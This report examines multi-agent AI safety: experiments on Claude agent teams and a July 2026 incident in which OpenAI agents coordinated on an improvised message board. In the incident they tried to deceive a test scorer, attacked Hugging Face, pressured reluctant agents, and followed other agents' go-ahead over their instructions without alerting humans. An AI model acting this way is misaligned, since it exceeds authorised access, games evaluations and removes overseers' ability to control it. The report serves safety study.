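Most of the single agent's advantage disappears after the adjustment, as it should if teams do worse because nobody checks the whole system. The sepsis gap may therefore reflect poor engineering as much as a preference for saving money. The evidence for the mechanism isn't conclusive. The model that labelled the records had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support every label with a quotation. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

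The safety lead is a coder who is responsible for the whole system and can change any file. The safety document is a set of requirements that the manager writes before dividing the work. The document didn't make agents test more often, so it probably helped by making each coder more cautious. Using both was the most reliable remedy. It brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level with every model. It also brought the recommender teams to within a few points of that level with every model except Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained.

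Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. On consulting proposals with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead was enough to raise the team above the single agent. All these results come from Claude models, so the remedies may work differently with other models.

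### The July 2026 episode

The agents in these experiments were supposed to interact, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found each other during a test of hacking ability, and many went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

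Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. One left a request for help, others found it, and within hours more than 50 were exchanging messages. They soon worked out the answers the test required, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check this, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

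Working together made the agents more capable. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, they relied on attack methods that others had posted. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of what the group did, even if it had run for a long time.

Some agents gave up their own tasks for the group. Some experiments could end an agent's run, so coordinators recruited agents that had little time left, and some coordinators pressed those that hesitated. One agent with a large remaining budget objected that it would lose its chance to succeed, but agreed after others urged it on. Many volunteers thought they were already disqualified, so the sacrifice was often smaller than it looks. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own when the danger to its task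 seemed too great.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent joined. A few refused. One participating agent vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access, because it thought this was probably unwanted contact or social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because an action was unauthorised, then continued when another agent, which had no authority to give permission, told it to go ahead.

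The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. It made mistakes, some of which they didn't notice for a while, and it was one of the models that had taken part. They can't rule out that it misled them.

### Did training for teamwork contribute?

On some tasks, OpenAI trains its models to delegate work and exchange messages through an official tool. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes rare cases in training where agents without this tool improvised ways to communicate, which further training then reinforced. OpenAI believes this behaviour began as a generalisation from teamwork training, where working with other agents helps. In one training run that contributed to an internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

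That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a review of training records after the event. Establishing the cause would require comparing the model with one trained the same way but without the teamwork tasks. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training and could not run the internal model. One OpenAI researcher told them that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers.

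The agents' willingness to take risks for others is harder to explain. An agent that optimizes only its own score has no reason to run an experiment that can only lower that score, but one trained on a shared team reward might. OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from the investigators' report, so it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the agents learned to take such risks from a shared reward.

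Teamwork training also wouldn't explain why the agents tried to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that could work for longer were more likely to join. Complex forms of cheating had also become more common during training, and some had earned rewards. In a later test, adding the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products made agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task.

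OpenAI is building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. These tasks need to distinguish instructions from information, because Anthropic's groups of agents failed when they gave too little weight to information from one member.
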